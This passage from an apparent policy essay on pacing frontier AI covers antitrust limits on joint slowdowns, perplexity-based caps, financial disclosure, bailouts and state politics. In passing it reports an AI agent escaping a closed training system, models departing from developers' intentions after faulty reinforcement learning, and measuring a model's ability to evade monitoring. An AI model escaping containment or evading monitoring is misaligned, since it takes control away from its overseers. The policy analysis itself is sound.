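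Exempting small companies would answer much of this objection, and California already imposes most of its duties only on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. But VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates also worry about smaller models, especially ones that people can download and strip of their safeguards. Rules that reduced competition might also make a race safer, since in most race models the danger rises with the number of labs. But OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argues that competition helps prevent a concentration of power.

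Sacks had also asked in September why labs needed the government's permission to slow down (Bolt, 2026, *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff*). They don't, as Anthropic's six-week delay shows. OpenAI also paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped from its closed training system, and said the pause came "at a real competitive cost". Labs can therefore slow down alone for a few weeks, but the 14-day wait suggests they will do less alone than they think the industry should do together.

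Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, questions whether the industry should police itself at all, and points out that Anthropic was ahead in the race and preparing to sell shares when it proposed a slowdown. A company that is ahead might well want rules that preserve its lead. That is a good reason to let someone else write the rules, but it doesn't show that the rules Amodei wants are bad.

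### Antitrust limits

On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that their leaders' public support for an AI slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement between competitors. The Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* that Amodei had asked for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman said safety work did not need to wait for one.

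American law generally allows a company to slow down on its own, but not to agree with rivals to supply less. Safety may not be a defence, since in 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineers' association's argument that competitive bidding would lead to dangerous buildings. But courts usually protect companies that jointly ask the government for a law, even one that would reduce competition. Asking for Amodei's proposed law is therefore legally safer than making a private agreement about OpenAI's limits. Most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce in November opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. That guidance might be enough to let labs share safety tests.

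### The trouble with perplexity

OpenAI suggests basing its limits on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. If the model gives the correct words probabilities p₁ to p_N, its perplexity is

exp[−(ln p₁ + … + ln p_N)/N]

A model that gave every correct word a one-in-eight chance would have a perplexity of 8, and better models score lower. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) proposed the measure and published OpenAI's scores, although this gave competitors a clearer view of the company's progress.

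In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Anthropic's Jared Kaplan responds that perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, covers only pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns from text. It misses reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and receives rewards. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports his comparison of two OpenAI models. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but scores 137 on Anthropic's index of general ability, against 149 for o3, so a limit on perplexity would have stopped the weaker model first.

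Kaplan also thinks labs could make the number worse without weakening the model, at almost no cost. A lab under financial pressure would have a strong reason to do so. Other labs might put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that depart from their developers' intentions. Anthropic has evidence that faulty reinforcement learning exercises contributed to some of its recent incidents.

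A cap could still slow progress. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, found that among models anyone can download, those with the same perplexity improved about 52 percent as fast as the best models overall. If the leading labs followed the same pattern, a cap would at most roughly halve the speed of progress. Ivanov doubts that the pattern would hold once labs had to put all their effort into other methods. Kaplan would add measures of a finished model's general ability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research. Embedded evaluators could check these measures, which would be harder for a lab to manipulate than a single number it calculates itself.

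### Financial rules

Regulators could also try to reduce the pressure at its source by making companies disclose the most they might have to pay each year under leases, guarantees and computing contracts. Investors who saw all of Meta's obligations for Hyperion, for example, might charge more to finance the next campus. Companies would then build less and have smaller bills later, much as deposits for electricity connections discourage speculative projects.

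This would mainly protect investors, because Meta's profits already let it delay a model. Disclosure would do more for safety at a lab such as OpenAI if it showed each quarter's minimum payments next to the cash available to meet them. Evaluators would then know when the company was under most pressure and could examine its releases more closely. But more frequent disclosure could make managers more anxious about short-term results. Relief from that pressure may be why injuries fell after private equity funds took companies off the stock market.

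Lending limits have a similar timing problem. International rules generally cap a bank's exposure to one group of connected borrowers at 25 percent of its core capital. A bank with $100 billion of core capital could lend Meta up to $25 billion, or $75 billion in total to Meta and two of its special purpose vehicles if supervisors treated the three as unconnected. Closing that gap before a bust would leave banks safer and might restrain borrowing. Injuries rose at indebted companies when credit froze in 2007, so suddenly enforcing a tighter limit when labs needed to refinance could make them rush. Bank rules also don't cover private credit funds.

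Borrowing is cheaper when lenders expect the government to rescue the borrower. Suppose lenders see a 10 percent chance that a $10 billion loan will default and lose them 60 percent of their money. Their expected loss is $600 million. If they think the government would cover half of any loss, their expected loss falls to $300 million, and they can accept a lower interest rate. The borrower then takes on more debt than it otherwise would.

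In November 2025 OpenAI's finance chief suggested that the government might "backstop" AI financing, then withdrew the remark. Sacks replied that there would be no federal bailout for AI, because other labs would replace one that failed. Such promises are hard to keep. A 2010 law stops the Federal Reserve from rescuing a single company with an emergency loan, but Congress could still vote for a rescue. Atif Mian, Amir Sufi and Francesco Trebbi found that members of Congress who had received more money from financial companies were more likely to support the 2008 bank rescue.

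If lenders believed in advance that the government would refuse to bail out AI labs, labs would probably take on less debt and face less pressure to release early. But refusing a bailout in the middle of a bust could give a desperate lab a strong reason to release whatever it had. The government could let shareholders and lenders take their losses while protecting the safety work. American nuclear operators, for example, must set money aside for dismantling their reactors. If labs had to do the same for testing and security, creditors could not take that money in a bankruptcy. The fund would pay for the tests, but not for the revenue lost while they were running.

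### Governments that depend on AI investment

Governments also have money at stake. Van Nieuwerburgh calculates that AI infrastructure accounted for essentially all American economic growth in the last quarter of 2025, and cites research showing that state and local subsidies help determine where companies build data centres. A government that competes for this investment has a reason to avoid rules that might drive it away.

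Some politicians have openly given economic reasons for rejecting AI rules. When California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a stricter AI safety bill in 2024, he noted that the state was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. In 2025 Virginia's governor, Glenn Youngkin, vetoed a bill on high-risk uses of AI, saying it would harm job creation and investment. Virginia has more data centres than any other state. These statements are better evidence of economic motives than the vetoes alone, though governors may also cite economic reasons in place of less popular ones.

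California is also the best counterexample. Its budget depends heavily on income tax from people who own technology shares, yet in 2025 it passed the first American law on the safety of the most capable models. The law was weaker than the bill Newsom had vetoed, so dependence on AI may affect how strict a state's rules are more than whether it has any. Nobody seems to have tested this properly, but researchers could compare how legislators voted on AI before and after a large data centre came to their district.

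Evidence on lobbying is mixed too. Leading the Future, a political group funded by investors and by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, started in 2025 with more than $100 million to oppose strict state rules. Anthropic gave $20 million to an opposing group. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI laws, though much of the industry had wanted the ban. *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) reports that by October 2026 AI leaders were becoming a political liability in Washington. That would make their support less useful to politicians.

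The political scientist Frank Baumgartner and colleagues followed 98 issues in Washington for a 2009 book and found little connection between how much money a side had and whether it won. On most issues, policy did not change during the study. This favours whoever is content with the current rules, so the labs now asking Congress for a law are at a disadvantage.
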